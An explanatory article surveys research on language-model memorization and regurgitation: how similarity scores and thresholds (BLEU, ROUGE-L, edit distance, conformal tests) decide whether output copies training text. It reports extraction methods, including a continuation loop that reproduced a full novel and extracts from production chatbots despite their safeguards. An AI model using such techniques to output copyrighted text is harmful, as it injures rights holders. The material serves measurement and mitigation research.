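# Can similarity-score thresholds reliably govern model memorization and verbatim regurgitation?

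## What are memorization, extraction and regurgitation?

A large language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of existing writing, its training text, and it sometimes reproduces parts of that writing word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) recorded an extreme case in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta offers for download, the opening of the first Harry Potter novel as far as "Mr. and Mrs. D", and let it continue. A short program fed the model's output back to it and inserted the next chapter heading wherever the model stopped at the end of a chapter. The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting, or were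 American spellings where the researchers' copy had British ones.

That figure is a similarity score, a number for how close two texts are under a stated measure. A researcher, software developer or court using the score to make a decision also needs a threshold, which is the score, or the length of matching text, above which they will treat an output as a copy. A copy of a whole novel is easy to recognise without a threshold. The hard cases are a matching sentence of fifteen words, a close paraphrase, a stock phrase or a famous quotation, and the question is whether a threshold can sort these reliably.

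### How a model writes

Models read and write text as tokens. A token may be a short word, a fragment of a longer one or a punctuation mark, and 50 tokens make about 37 English words. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. For example, after "The dog barked at the", a model may give "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" (Lemley and Cooper, 2026, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*). A separate rule, the decoding procedure, then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a given prompt (the text a user supplies) produces the same output every time. Many systems instead pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can produce many different texts.

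The probabilities come from the model's weights, which in Llama 3.1 70B are about 70 billion numbers. Training gradually adjusts them so that the token that actually comes next in the training text gets a higher probability. In a memorized passage, the token from the original gets almost all of the probability at nearly every step. The weights don't contain the novel as a file, and Lemley and Cooper note that even the people who build a model generally cannot say where in it a given passage is stored.

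Long exact matches are strong evidence of memorization because a model is unlikely to produce them by chance. Suppose a model gives each correct token a probability of 90 percent, which is very high for ordinary prose. The chance of producing 50 correct tokens in a row is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. If the probability per token is 50 percent, the chance falls to roughly one in a quadrillion.

### Three words for three things

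Memorization means that a model's weights encode specific training text, whether or not that text ever appears in an output. Extraction is getting a model to output memorized text, usually as a deliberate test. Regurgitation is when a model outputs memorized training text that the prompt did not supply, whether or not anyone was looking for it. The regurgitated text may be verbatim or near-verbatim, meaning identical except for small differences such as punctuation, spelling or a few words.

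These definitions follow Cooper and Grimmelmann's *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), an essay written to give lawyers a firm technical vocabulary. Lemley and Cooper use "regurgitation" only for copying that nobody intended, while Cooper and Grimmelmann also count every successful extraction. The wider definition suits a discussion of similarity scores because a score depends on the output, not the user's intent.

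If a model regurgitates a passage, its weights must encode that passage; as Cooper and Grimmelmann put it, "There is nowhere else it could be." But a model may also have memorized text that no test brings out. They compare this to Google Books, whose database holds complete scans even though its search page permanently withholds one complete page in ten. Language models behave somewhat similarly. The usual extraction test gives the model the opening of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest, and a longer opening often brings out more. With 50-token prompts, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues could extract about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B, in 50-token pieces. With 800-token prompts, they could extract nearly 80 percent from the same weights.

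A failed extraction test is therefore weak evidence that a model has not memorized a text. Llama's training text also included Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, but when Lemley and Cooper prompted the model with the book's first sentences, it continued with a different story. That story named the hero, James Stark, whom the prompt had not mentioned, so the weights held some information about the book. It remains unknown whether they also hold long passages that the test could not extract. Most of the 200 books in the 2025 experiments yielded as little as this one.

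Success in an extraction test also does not mean that ordinary users will see the text. The tester typically has a copy of the book to prompt with, uses a version of the model not trained as a chatbot, and may count a passage as extracted if it would appear once in a thousand attempts. Commercial products also add safeguards against verbatim output. However, *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports long extracts of copyrighted books from four such products, so the absence of copied text in everyday use is only weak evidence that the weights do not contain it.

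An output can match training text exactly, and so get a high similarity score, without being memorized. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes sequences that simply count upwards, such as numbered lines of computer code, which a model can continue perfectly even if they never appeared in training. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab found a less obvious case in Pythia 6.9B, an open research model. It correctly completed a list of medical abbreviations that occurred only once in its training text, apparently having memorized it from a single exposure. But a copy of the model saved before training reached that list completed it too, because the abbreviations were predictable to a model trained on enough medical writing. The remedy is a matched comparison, in which researchers run the same test on similar text that the model cannot have seen, to measure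 how often predictability alone produces a match.

### Why some texts stick

Repetition is the best-established cause of memorization. Each time a passage recurs in the training text, training again raises the probability of its exact wording. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models on text into which they had inserted passages between zero and 256 times. They assigned the number of copies at random so that they could attribute differences in memorization to repetition rather than to the kind of passage. Memorization rose with the number of copies. Passages with the same number of copies were memorized less strongly when the training text was five times larger, and larger models needed fewer copies than smaller ones. When the researchers inserted passages only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorized them.

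The number of copies needed for memorization to show depends on the measure. In one Hubble model, Wikipedia passages with four copies had a detectably higher probability than passages with none, but a test for exact continuation showed no difference until there were 16 copies. Memorization of rarely repeated text is harder to explain. The Stanford AI Lab researchers concluded that memorization requires a good deal of repetition. Prashanth and colleagues sorted the passages that the Pythia models reproduce exactly and found that most had at least six copies in the training text. But the share of passages with fewer copies and no simple pattern rose from 4.49 percent in the smallest model to 11.34 percent in the largest. Some of these may be predictable text like the medical list, since the researchers' pattern filter caught only counting and plain repetition.

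People often want exact copies of text that is widely repeated. The heavily duplicated passages in the Pythia study included Bible verses and software licences, and a programmer who asks for a licence needs its exact wording. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, give the Gettysburg Address and the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* as things a user may reasonably request, and the same is true of idioms. They argue that a model's recall of quotations and its unwanted copying come from the same mechanism, which makes the two difficult to separate. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) describes planting altered sequences in the training text because wanted and unwanted memorization are hard to tell apart in real writing. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) adds that whether memorization is undesirable depends on who is judging (developer,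 user or copyright holder) and on the context in which the text appears.

### Text that never came from the weights

Many chat products run a web search before they answer and put the pages they find in the model's prompt. The model may then copy from those pages. The trade publication PPC Land calls this grounded reproduction and notes that it looks identical to regurgitation. Anyone who has to fix the copying or answer for it needs to know which kind it is. If the text came from the weights, the training text and the model are in question. Retraining the model would not stop it from copying search results, so in that case the questions are about the crawler, the index and the product.

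Users can also supply the text themselves. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the simplest example, a prompt that begins "Repeat after me" and then quotes the first sentence of *Harry Potter*. A chatbot that complies will score a perfect match, but this shows only that it follows instructions. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OLMo 2 32B Instruct with 3,000 passages from training text and 3,000 from elsewhere, and the model repeated both sets equally often. Real experiments can have a milder version of this problem, for instance when the prompt contains a detailed summary that keeps some of the book's own phrases.

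A similarity check compares an output with a source, so it returns the same score in all of these cases. To tell them apart, an investigator needs to know what was in the prompt, including anything a search tool added.

### Four jobs for one line

People use thresholds for several purposes. One is to provide evidence of memorization. For example, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues counted a 50-token passage as extracted only if the model had at least a 0.1 percent chance of producing it from the preceding 50 tokens. Another is to run an output filter, which is separate from the model and blocks or changes generated text before it reaches the user.

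Others want to use it as a legal line. According to PPC Land, the *New York Times* and *Daily News* plaintiffs suing OpenAI and Microsoft sought judgment without a jury only for outputs that match 80 percent of an article's three-word sequences and share a sixteen-word run with it. Cooper and Grimmelmann doubt that simple thresholds can capture how copyright law judges similarity.

The remaining use is to train a model to score lower. Chen and colleagues used an overlap score to find the 16,000 passages that Llama 3.1 8B reproduced most closely, then trained the model to give paraphrases a higher probability than the originals. The share of book excerpts that the model reproduced closely fell from 15.6 to 1.6 percent, and its success rate at reciting well-known books and poems on request fell from 26.5 to 1.5 percent.

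Each of these uses can produce two kinds of error. A false positive flags text that the model did not copy, and a false negative misses text that it did. Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives and increases false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. No threshold avoids both unless copied and uncopied texts fall into separate score ranges. How much harm an error does, and to whom, depends on the use.

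| Job | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of memorization | Researchers mistake predictable text for memorized text | Memorized text goes uncounted |
| Output filter | A user loses a harmless answer | A copied passage reaches the user |
| Legal line | A developer is liable for text that its model did not copy | A writer has no remedy for real copying |
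| Training signal | The model loses ordinary phrases | Copying that the score does not register continues |

Researchers mostly guard against false positives. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues deliberately set a high threshold and describe their results as a lower bound. The test that Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues propose fixes the false positive rate in advance but leaves false negatives unmeasured. This makes sense for a scientific claim, where a false positive does more harm than a false negative. But an output filter that used the 50-token convention would let through every copied passage of 49 tokens, which is a long sentence or two.

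A filter can fail without making either kind of error. For example, a filter that blocks the Gettysburg Address correctly identifies copied text but still keeps the user from getting the speech.

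## How is similarity to training text measured and turned into a threshold?

A similarity score comes from comparing two texts by some rule. Several of the usual rules predate the concern with memorization. Engineers designed BLEU to grade machine translations and ROUGE to grade computer-written summaries, both by counting the words and phrases that the machine's text shares with a human's. Memorization researchers use these rules to compare a model's output with its training text, and they add a cut-off.

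The rules can disagree sharply about a single sentence. Take this invented original, which has 13 words:

> The old lamp burned all night while the harbour slept under quiet snow.

Suppose a model produces one of these:

- A: The old lamp glowed all night while the harbour slept under soft snow.
- B: All night an old lantern shone as snow fell softly on the sleeping harbour.
- C: The harbour froze that winter and the fishermen left their boats ashore.

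A changes two words of the original. B describes the same scene in new words, and C is a different sentence that also mentions a harbour. To score them, we treat each word as one unit and ignore capital letters.

### Counting shared words

The longest common substring is the longest unbroken run of words that appears in both texts. A and the original share "all night while the harbour slept under", a run of 7 words. B shares only "all night" with the original, and C only "the harbour". *Extracting books from production language models* turns the run into a score:

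score = words in the longest shared run ÷ words in the source

That gives A a score of 7/13, or 0.54. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) divides by the length of the shorter text, so the same run can produce a higher score.

The measure counts only the longest unbroken run of matching words. A keeps eleven of the original's words, but "glowed" breaks the match after the third word and "soft" breaks it again near the end, so its score is seven. Replacing every eighth word of a novel would leave no matching run longer than seven words.

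The researchers in the book experiments repaired small breaks of this kind to measure how much of a novel they had recovered. Their program finds all the shared runs, joins those at most two words apart, and discards any still shorter than 20 words. It then joins runs up to ten words apart and keeps only those with at least 100 matching words. The score, called near-verbatim recall, is the number of remaining matching words divided by the length of the book. In one output from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the program joined six fragments of *Frankenstein* into a single 141-word passage. In an output from Gemini 2.5 Pro, it discarded the matches with *The Da Vinci Code* because they were too short. The program follows the order of the book, so it can miss passages that the model reproduces out of sequence.

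N-gram overlap uses shorter runs and counts all of them:

n-gram overlap = shared n-grams ÷ all n-grams in one of the texts

*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004), which introduced that family of measures, divides the number of shared n-grams by the number in the source, while *ParaPO* (Chen et al.) divides it by the number in the output. The original lamp sentence contains eleven three-word runs, of which A keeps six and B and C keep none. The choice of n matters a great deal, since A keeps eight of the original's twelve two-word runs but none of its eight-word runs.

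N-gram overlap also ignores where the shared runs appear in the text. In Lin's example, the source reads "police killed the gunman". Both "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" share exactly one two-word run with it, "the gunman", so they get the same score, although the police do the killing only in the first.

ROUGE-L separates these two sentences. It uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

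ROUGE-L = words in the longest common subsequence ÷ words in the source

"Police kill the gunman" scores 3/4 and "the gunman kill police" scores 2/4. Among the lamp sentences, A scores 11/13, B scores 4/13 for "all", "night", "the" and "harbour", and C scores 2/13 for "the" and "harbour".

Lin also gives a version that divides by the length of the output and one that combines the two, so papers that report "ROUGE-L" do not always report the same quantity. Chen and colleagues divide by the source's length alone, while *CLaw* (2025), a test of models' knowledge of Chinese law, uses the combined form. Dividing by the source's length alone does not penalize extra words, and a long output has more chances to contain the source's common words in the right order.

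Allowing gaps also hides whether a match is continuous. If the source is the sequence 1 2 3 4 5 6 7, then 1 2 3 4 8 9 10 and 1 8 2 9 3 10 4 both score 4/7, although only the first contains an unbroken run. Lin proposed a weighted variant that rewards consecutive matches and gives them 0.57 and 0.29, respectively. Unrelated texts also score points for shared words such as "the" and "and". In *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open family of language models, unrelated books score about 0.18, so in practice the scale starts well above zero.

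BLEU combines runs of several lengths. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, used it to find near-copies that a test for exact matches would miss. The formula is

BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

where p1 is the share of the output's single words that also occur in the source, p2 is the same share for two-word runs, and so on up to four. BP is a penalty for short outputs. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the source and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r is the length of the source and c the length of the output. For A the four shares are 11/13, 8/12, 6/11 and 4/10, which gives a BLEU of 0.59. B and C share no three-word run with the original, so one factor is zero and the whole score is zero.

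Changing one word in the middle of a passage alters four of its four-word runs, so scattered edits lower BLEU quickly. BLEU ignores the position of matching text, so a copy of an article with its paragraphs reordered would score almost as high as an exact copy.

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. A is 2 edits from the original. *CLaw* converts the distance into a similarity:

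similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

This gives A a score of 0.85. Ippolito and colleagues call the quotient "EditSim" but don't subtract it from one, so a lower number in their formula means a closer match. Anyone reusing a cut-off from another paper has to check whether higher or lower scores mean a closer match.

Edit distance handles reordering badly. No sequence of edits is shorter than replacing or inserting all 14 of B's words, so its distance is 14. C's distance is 11, because its two uses of "the" line up with those in the original. By this measure, the unrelated sentence is closer to the original than the paraphrase is.

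| Measure | A (two words changed) | B (paraphrase) | C (different sentence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest shared run | 7 words | 2 words | 2 words |
| Three-word runs kept | 6 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| ROUGE-L | 11/13 (0.85) | 4/13 (0.31) | 2/13 (0.15) |
| BLEU | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit distance | 2 | 14 | 11 |

Hamming distance, a simpler related measure, counts the positions at which two texts differ. If an output leaves out the first word of a passage, every later word shifts by one place and almost all of them count as errors.

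Researchers who use edit distance usually set a tolerance, the maximum number of edits they will accept. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, accepted up to five edits in 50 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, even a tolerance of two substitutions admits more than a trillion variants of a 50-token passage. A model would write almost none of them, but the few likely ones can substantially raise the chance of a match. Given the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B has a 14.3 percent chance of continuing it exactly, and a chance of at least 35.8 percent if two close variants also count.

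### Comparing meaning

None of these measures gives B much credit, because B shares few words with the original. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and the usual way to compare two embeddings, u and v, is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths as vectors, so only their directions affect the score. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way.

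*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) arranges the measures on a scale from wording to meaning. ROUGE-L is at the wording end, and cosine similarity of whole passages is at the meaning end. BERTScore is in the middle. It uses context-dependent embeddings to pair each token of one text with the most similar token of the other.

A whole-passage score ignores exact wording by design, but exact wording is what distinguishes a verbatim copy from a summary. The score also cannot show which words match. It depends on the embedding model, so a cut-off that works with one model may not work with another. Experiments are needed to determine whether any cut-off can separate B from an independent sentence about a snowy harbour.

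Cosine similarity can measure shared words rather than meaning. One of the matching rules in *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* computes it on TF-IDF vectors, which are word counts that give extra weight to rare words. Under that rule, "lantern" in B would not count as a match for "lamp".

*COPYBENCH* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) measures non-literal copying, which means reproducing a work's plot, characters or structure in different words. The researchers used GPT-4 to extract about twenty key events from a published study guide to each novel. They then had the models under test write stories and used a smaller model to check which events appeared in each one. A story counted as copying if the overlap exceeded a threshold of five events. Compared with human annotations, the automatic check had an F1 score of 0.76 out of 1, a measure that reflects both missed events and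 false alarms. For Llama 3 8B, 2.3 percent of stories exceeded the threshold, but only 0.2 percent of its attempts to continue a passage came close to the actual wording.

### How researchers chose their cut-offs

A rule that flags shared runs of eight words or more would flag none of the three lamp sentences. A ROUGE-L cut-off between 4/13 and 11/13 would flag only A. Flagging B too would require a cut-off below 0.31, which is not far above the 0.18 that unrelated books score on average. A BLEU cut-off of 0.75 would also flag none of them, although two changed words lower the score more in a 13-word sentence than in the longer passages for which researchers use that cut-off.

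| Threshold | Text compared | Used by | How they chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 50 tokens | Standard extraction test, as *Extracting books from production language models* describes it | Convention; a match this long is very unlikely without memorization |
| BLEU over 0.75 | 50 tokens | Ippolito and colleagues | Reading examples |
| BLEU of 0.75 or more | 20 tokens | *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) | A working criterion for approximate memorization |
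| ROUGE-L over 0.5 | 32 tokens (web) or 50 tokens (books) | Chen and colleagues, *ParaPO* | Half the length of the source |
| ROUGE-L over 0.8 | 50 words | Chen and colleagues, *COPYBENCH* | Set for the study, to pick out almost exact copies |
| At most 5 edits | 50 tokens | Cooper and colleagues | The loosest of the tolerances they tested, from 0 to 5 |
| Longest run at least 60 percent of the source | End of a book's opening lines | *Extracting books from production language models* | Early trials; below this, extracting the rest was not feasible |
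| 100 matching words | A whole book | *Extracting books from production language models* | Set well above the usual 50 tokens, to exclude chance matches |

Ippolito and colleagues chose the BLEU threshold of 0.75 by reading pairs of outputs and sources. They reported that every pair above it showed unambiguous memorization, as did some pairs below it. Pop lyrics with small changes in each verse scored 0.79. An output that closely followed the opening of a copyright waiver before drifting into different legal wording scored 0.76. Replacing exact matching with this threshold as much as doubled the share of passages counted as memorized. The researchers warned that the definition might both overcount and undercount, and that a human judge might not recognise every flagged case as a copy, so they advised against simply adopting it as a filter.

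*Output Vector Editing* later used the same BLEU threshold of 0.75, but on 20 tokens instead of 50, and on token IDs instead of the decoded text. Changing one token in 20 breaks a much larger share of the four-token sequences than changing one in 50, so a BLEU of 0.75 means something different in the two studies.

Two papers led by Tong Chen use different ROUGE-L cut-offs, 0.8 in *COPYBENCH* and 0.5 in *ParaPO*. In *COPYBENCH*, Llama 3 8B exceeded the cut-off in 0.2 percent of tests on novels. In *ParaPO*, the closely related Llama 3.1 8B did so in 15.6 percent. The books, prompts and passage lengths also differed, so the cut-off explains only part of the gap, but a reader who saw only the two percentages could easily mistake the gap for a large change between model versions.

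In *COPYBENCH*, Chen and colleagues reported the share of outputs above a threshold instead of an average score. Most outputs scored low and a few scored very high, so an average would have hidden the few that were nearly exact copies.

Cooper and colleagues applied three thresholds to the same outputs from Llama 2 70B, tested on *Winnie-the-Pooh*. They counted a passage if the model had at least a 0.1 percent chance of producing a match, their usual minimum. Requiring an exact match gave 624 passages, allowing up to five edits gave 895, and requiring a BLEU score of at least 0.75 gave 1,012. In a control text that the model had not seen, no passages met the edit-distance or BLEU threshold.

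The two looser tests agreed on 889 passages. BLEU alone caught 123 others, in which the model had kept the words but changed line breaks, punctuation or formatting. Such changes can alter six to fifteen tokens, which is more than the edit tolerance allows. Edit distance alone caught six. Several of these were full of the book's invented words, and a few changes of capitals or dashes had broken up too many four-word runs for BLEU to catch them. The researchers inspected the disagreements by hand and judged that all of them were real copies.

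### Choices behind the number

A similarity threshold is hard to interpret without knowing the choices behind it, starting with the unit of comparison. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues require anyone testing for a near-verbatim match to set a length, a distance measure and a tolerance before deciding whether a text was in the training data. A fixed number of tokens covers fewer words in many other languages than in English. Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that blocked ten-token runs found repeatedly in the training text. It used GPT-Neo's vocabulary, which comes mainly from English, and blocked the three-word German phrase "zum neuen Vorsitzenden" ("to the new chairman"). They chose ten tokens because in their experience this didn't block most common English phrases, and because longer runs would have enlarged the stored list (a compressed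 index called a Bloom filter).

Different models also divide the same text into different tokens, so the same token threshold can correspond to different lengths of text. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring all matches in Llama 2 tokens, whichever model wrote the text. Its thresholds are a full match of at least 20 tokens or a shared run of at least 50. Counting characters also avoids the problem. At the time of the 2022 study, GitHub's filter for its coding assistant Copilot looked for matches of about 150 characters.

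The length of the source affects every score that divides by it. If a model copies only a 50-word paragraph from a 1,000-word article, the copied words give a ROUGE-L of 0.05 against the article and 1.0 against the paragraph. In the book experiments, GPT-4.1 reached the end of the first chapter of the first Harry Potter novel before it refused to continue, but the recovered text was only 4.0 percent of the book.

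Normalization removes differences that should not count, such as capital letters, extra spaces and punctuation, before texts are compared. If capitals counted, the longest run that B shares with the original would shrink from two words to one, because "All" would no longer match "all". Software can also apply a rule less thoroughly than documented. GitHub stated that its filter ignored whitespace, yet Ippolito and colleagues obtained copied code that differed from the original only in whitespace. They suspected that the model had replaced tabs with spaces.

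A tester must also decide what to compare the output with. The standard extraction test uses only the text that actually follows the prompt. Cooper and colleagues found a handful of cases where the model had reproduced a different passage of the same book almost word for word, and the test counted these as failures. Searching the whole training text would catch them, but it would also make chance matches more likely. When there are several sources, Lin's method compares the output with each one and keeps the highest score, so adding sources can raise the score but never lower it. C scores only 2/13 against the lamp sentence, but a large enough library will contain a sentence much closer to it. A cut-off that rarely flags uncopied text when there is one book to compare it with may therefore flag such text often when there are a million.

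A score also means something different when it combines matches from many sources. *ParaPO* reports that 17.3 percent of the 11-grams in Llama 3.1 8B's creative writing occurred somewhere in the Pile, a training collection of about 800 gigabytes. Those matches could come from thousands of documents, with only a phrase from each. The same table reports 15.6 percent for novels, also as a regurgitation score, but this is the share of test passages in which the model's continuation had a ROUGE-L above 0.5 with one particular book.

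## How long must a match be before it shows memorization?

Extraction researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 English words, before they treat an output as evidence of memorization. Cooper describes this as the field's standard minimum. It is a rule of thumb for ordinary prose, meant to exclude matches that a model could produce without having memorized anything.

Short matches of that kind are common. Cooper's example is the phrase "two cups on the table". If a model writes it and a novel contains it, those five words alone cannot show whether the model memorized the novel or wrote a kitchen scene in ordinary English.

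Longer matches are harder to explain this way because each additional token is another chance to diverge. A model that assigns each correct token a 90 percent probability will produce a particular ten-token continuation about one time in three and a particular 50-token continuation about one time in 200. At 60 percent per token, the odds are one in 165 for ten tokens and about one in 120 billion for 50.

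The number of attempts also matters. A coincidental match with odds of one in 200 is unlikely in any single output, but a tester who searches 30,000 outputs for matches to any part of a novel will find some.

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues measured how quickly coincidental matches become rarer as they get longer. They gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training text is public, 50 tokens from a Wikipedia article and let it continue by greedy decoding. It got the next token right for 65 percent of passages from its training text and 58 percent of passages from articles that appeared after its training ended. The gap was widest at three tokens, about ten percentage points, but the model still correctly continued more than a fifth of the unseen passages. At 50 tokens, it reproduced 0.74 percent of the seen passages and 0.02 percent of the unseen ones,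 or one in 5,000.

### Comparing with text the model cannot have seen

Cooper and colleagues require a matched comparison for any claim of memorization. Earlier studies often skipped this comparison or did it informally.

One published test for memorization can succeed on text the model never saw in training. It counts a text as memorized if a computer search can find a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues applied a slightly relaxed version to Llama 2 13B and a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". The search found a 14-token prompt for the 17-token line. It also succeeded on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training ended. The prompt for Brunson's remark contained several words of the remark, which the method allows. Llama 2 may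 well have memorized Gretzky's line, but success with this method doesn't show it.

The researchers turned the comparison into a statistical test:

1. Fix the procedure in advance, including the model, the decoding rule, the prompts and the score. The score is usually the probability that the model gives a passage when prompted with the text just before it.
2. Collect unseen passages, called controls, from the same kind of source and with the same format and length as the passages under test.
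3. Choose an acceptable false positive rate before looking at any scores.
4. Score the controls and use them to set the threshold.
5. Flag a passage as memorized only if it scores above the threshold.

The threshold comes from a quantity called the conformal p-value:

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) ÷ (number of controls + 1)

The test flags a passage if its p-value is no higher than the chosen rate. With 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1 percent, it flags a passage if at most four controls score at least as high. Four such controls give a p-value of 5/5,001, just under 0.1 percent, and a fifth raises it to 6/5,001, about 0.12 percent.

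The reasoning depends only on rank. If the passage under test is unseen, nothing distinguishes it from the 5,000 controls, so it is equally likely to land in any position when all 5,001 are sorted by score. Its chance of landing in the top five is 5/5,001. This holds for any distribution of scores, but the number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 5,000 controls, the lowest false positive rate it can guarantee is 1/5,001, or about 0.02 percent.

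The test also handles "repeat after me" prompts. These raise the controls' scores as much as those of the tested passages, so the threshold rises too and no passage exceeds it. The same should apply to repetitive text such as "I love you I love you", although the researchers checked that only informally.

### What passing the test means

If a passage passes the test, the model gives it a probability too high for ordinary unseen text of its kind. The researchers conclude that the passage, or a near-duplicate, was in the training text and that the model memorized it. The model may still have memorized a passage that fails the test.

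The false positive rate applies to each passage, so testing 5,000 unseen passages at a rate of 0.1 percent should produce about five false flags. Keeping the chance of even one false flag among them to 0.1 percent would take about five million controls. The rate is also an average over all the sets of controls researchers might have drawn. For any one set of 5,000 controls, they can say with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is below 0.18 percent.

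The test's accuracy depends on the quality of the controls. If the controls are less predictable than the passages under test, the threshold will be too low and the test will flag passages the model has not memorized. If some controls were in the training text, the threshold will be too high and the test will miss memorized passages. Cooper and colleagues consider the second error safer.

### Ten tokens and fifty tokens on Wikipedia

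The Wikipedia experiment used 5,000 passages from entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when OLMo 2's training text ends, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. Every prompt was 50 tokens long. The table's first three rows show exact matches under greedy decoding. The last two use the probability that the model produces each passage when it samples from its 40 most likely tokens at each step.

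| | 10-token continuation | 50-token continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Seen passages reproduced | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False positive floor, from unseen passages | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Floor as a share of the seen rate | about 24% | about 5% |
| Probability a passage must exceed, at a 0.1% false positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Seen passages above that, minus the false positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

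The floor is the p-value of an exact match. At ten tokens, the model reproduced 91 of the 5,000 controls, which gives a floor of 92/5,001, or 1.84 percent. A researcher who tested only seen passages would have attributed their whole 7.54 percent reproduction rate to memorization, although the model reproduced unseen passages about a quarter as often. At 50 tokens, it reproduced one control, which gives a floor of 0.04 percent. That passage contained older text that had probably been in the training data, so the real floor is probably lower.

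The last two rows show that the longer test finds more memorization, even though the model reproduces fewer long passages. Many unseen ten-token continuations are highly predictable, so one seen in training stands out only if the model is almost certain of it. The ten-token threshold of 0.95 requires an average probability of about 99.5 percent per token, while the 50-token threshold requires only about 79 percent.

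The researchers eventually found that 12 of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff, so a publication date after the end of training doesn't guarantee that a model has never seen a text. Ten of the 12 were among the highest scorers, and removing all 12 raised the estimate of memorized 50-token passages about sevenfold, from 0.44 to 3.06 percent, at the strictest setting.

### Measuring a whole book

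A single book has no larger population to sample from, so Cooper and colleagues used a simpler method, which they call a census. They paired four books from the training text of Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors, published after the model's December 2023 training cutoff. They divided each book into heavily overlapping windows, each with a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation, and computed the probability of every continuation. They then took the highest probability in the newer book, rounded it up to the next power of ten, and used the result as the threshold for the older book.

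The researchers first had to remove quotations from the newer books. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in the training text. They used the AI model Claude to trace high-scoring passages to earlier sources, and a person checked each passage before removing it.

| Book in the training text | Newer book used for comparison | Threshold | Share of book above it | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
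|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10^-21 | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10^-27 | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10^-24 | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10^-24 | almost none | almost none |

A probability of 10^-21 over 50 tokens is an average of about 38 percent per token, so these thresholds are less extreme than they look. After the researchers removed the quotations, no window in the newer Dan Brown novel exceeded that probability. Only one window passed the threshold in *Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder, so a book can be in the training text and leave almost no trace that this test detects.

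The census doesn't include a false positive rate. Its windows overlap, so they are not independent, and each threshold depends on one passage in one book. The last column partly addresses this weakness, since most of the coverage remains even when the threshold is 100,000 times higher. The census also counts quotations in the older books, so a famous passage quoted in one of them adds to that book's score even if the model learned the passage elsewhere.

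For some authors, a tester has no unseen writing to use for comparison. The Sherlock Holmes stories are almost certainly in every large model's training text, and Arthur Conan Doyle is dead. A tester would have to use other unseen mysteries or general English prose, which would make the claim weaker.

### Memorized but out of reach

A passage with a probability of 10^-21 can count as memorized even though nobody will ever see a model produce it. If a model has probability p of producing a passage on each attempt, it fails each time with probability 1 − p, and it fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the passage at least once is therefore

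1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 0.1 percent chance of producing a passage on each attempt, 1,000 attempts give a 63 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and reaching 95 percent takes 2,995 attempts. When the chance per attempt, p, is small, a tester needs about 3/p attempts to reach 95 percent. If p is 10^-21, that is 3 × 10^21 attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

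Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage "extractably memorized" only if it passes the matched comparison and the model would produce it within a realistic number of attempts. Their example of 100,000 attempts requires a probability of at least about 0.00003 per attempt. By that definition, 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, or 18.7 percent if up to five token edits are allowed. By comparison, 68.5 percent of the book counts as memorized verbatim.

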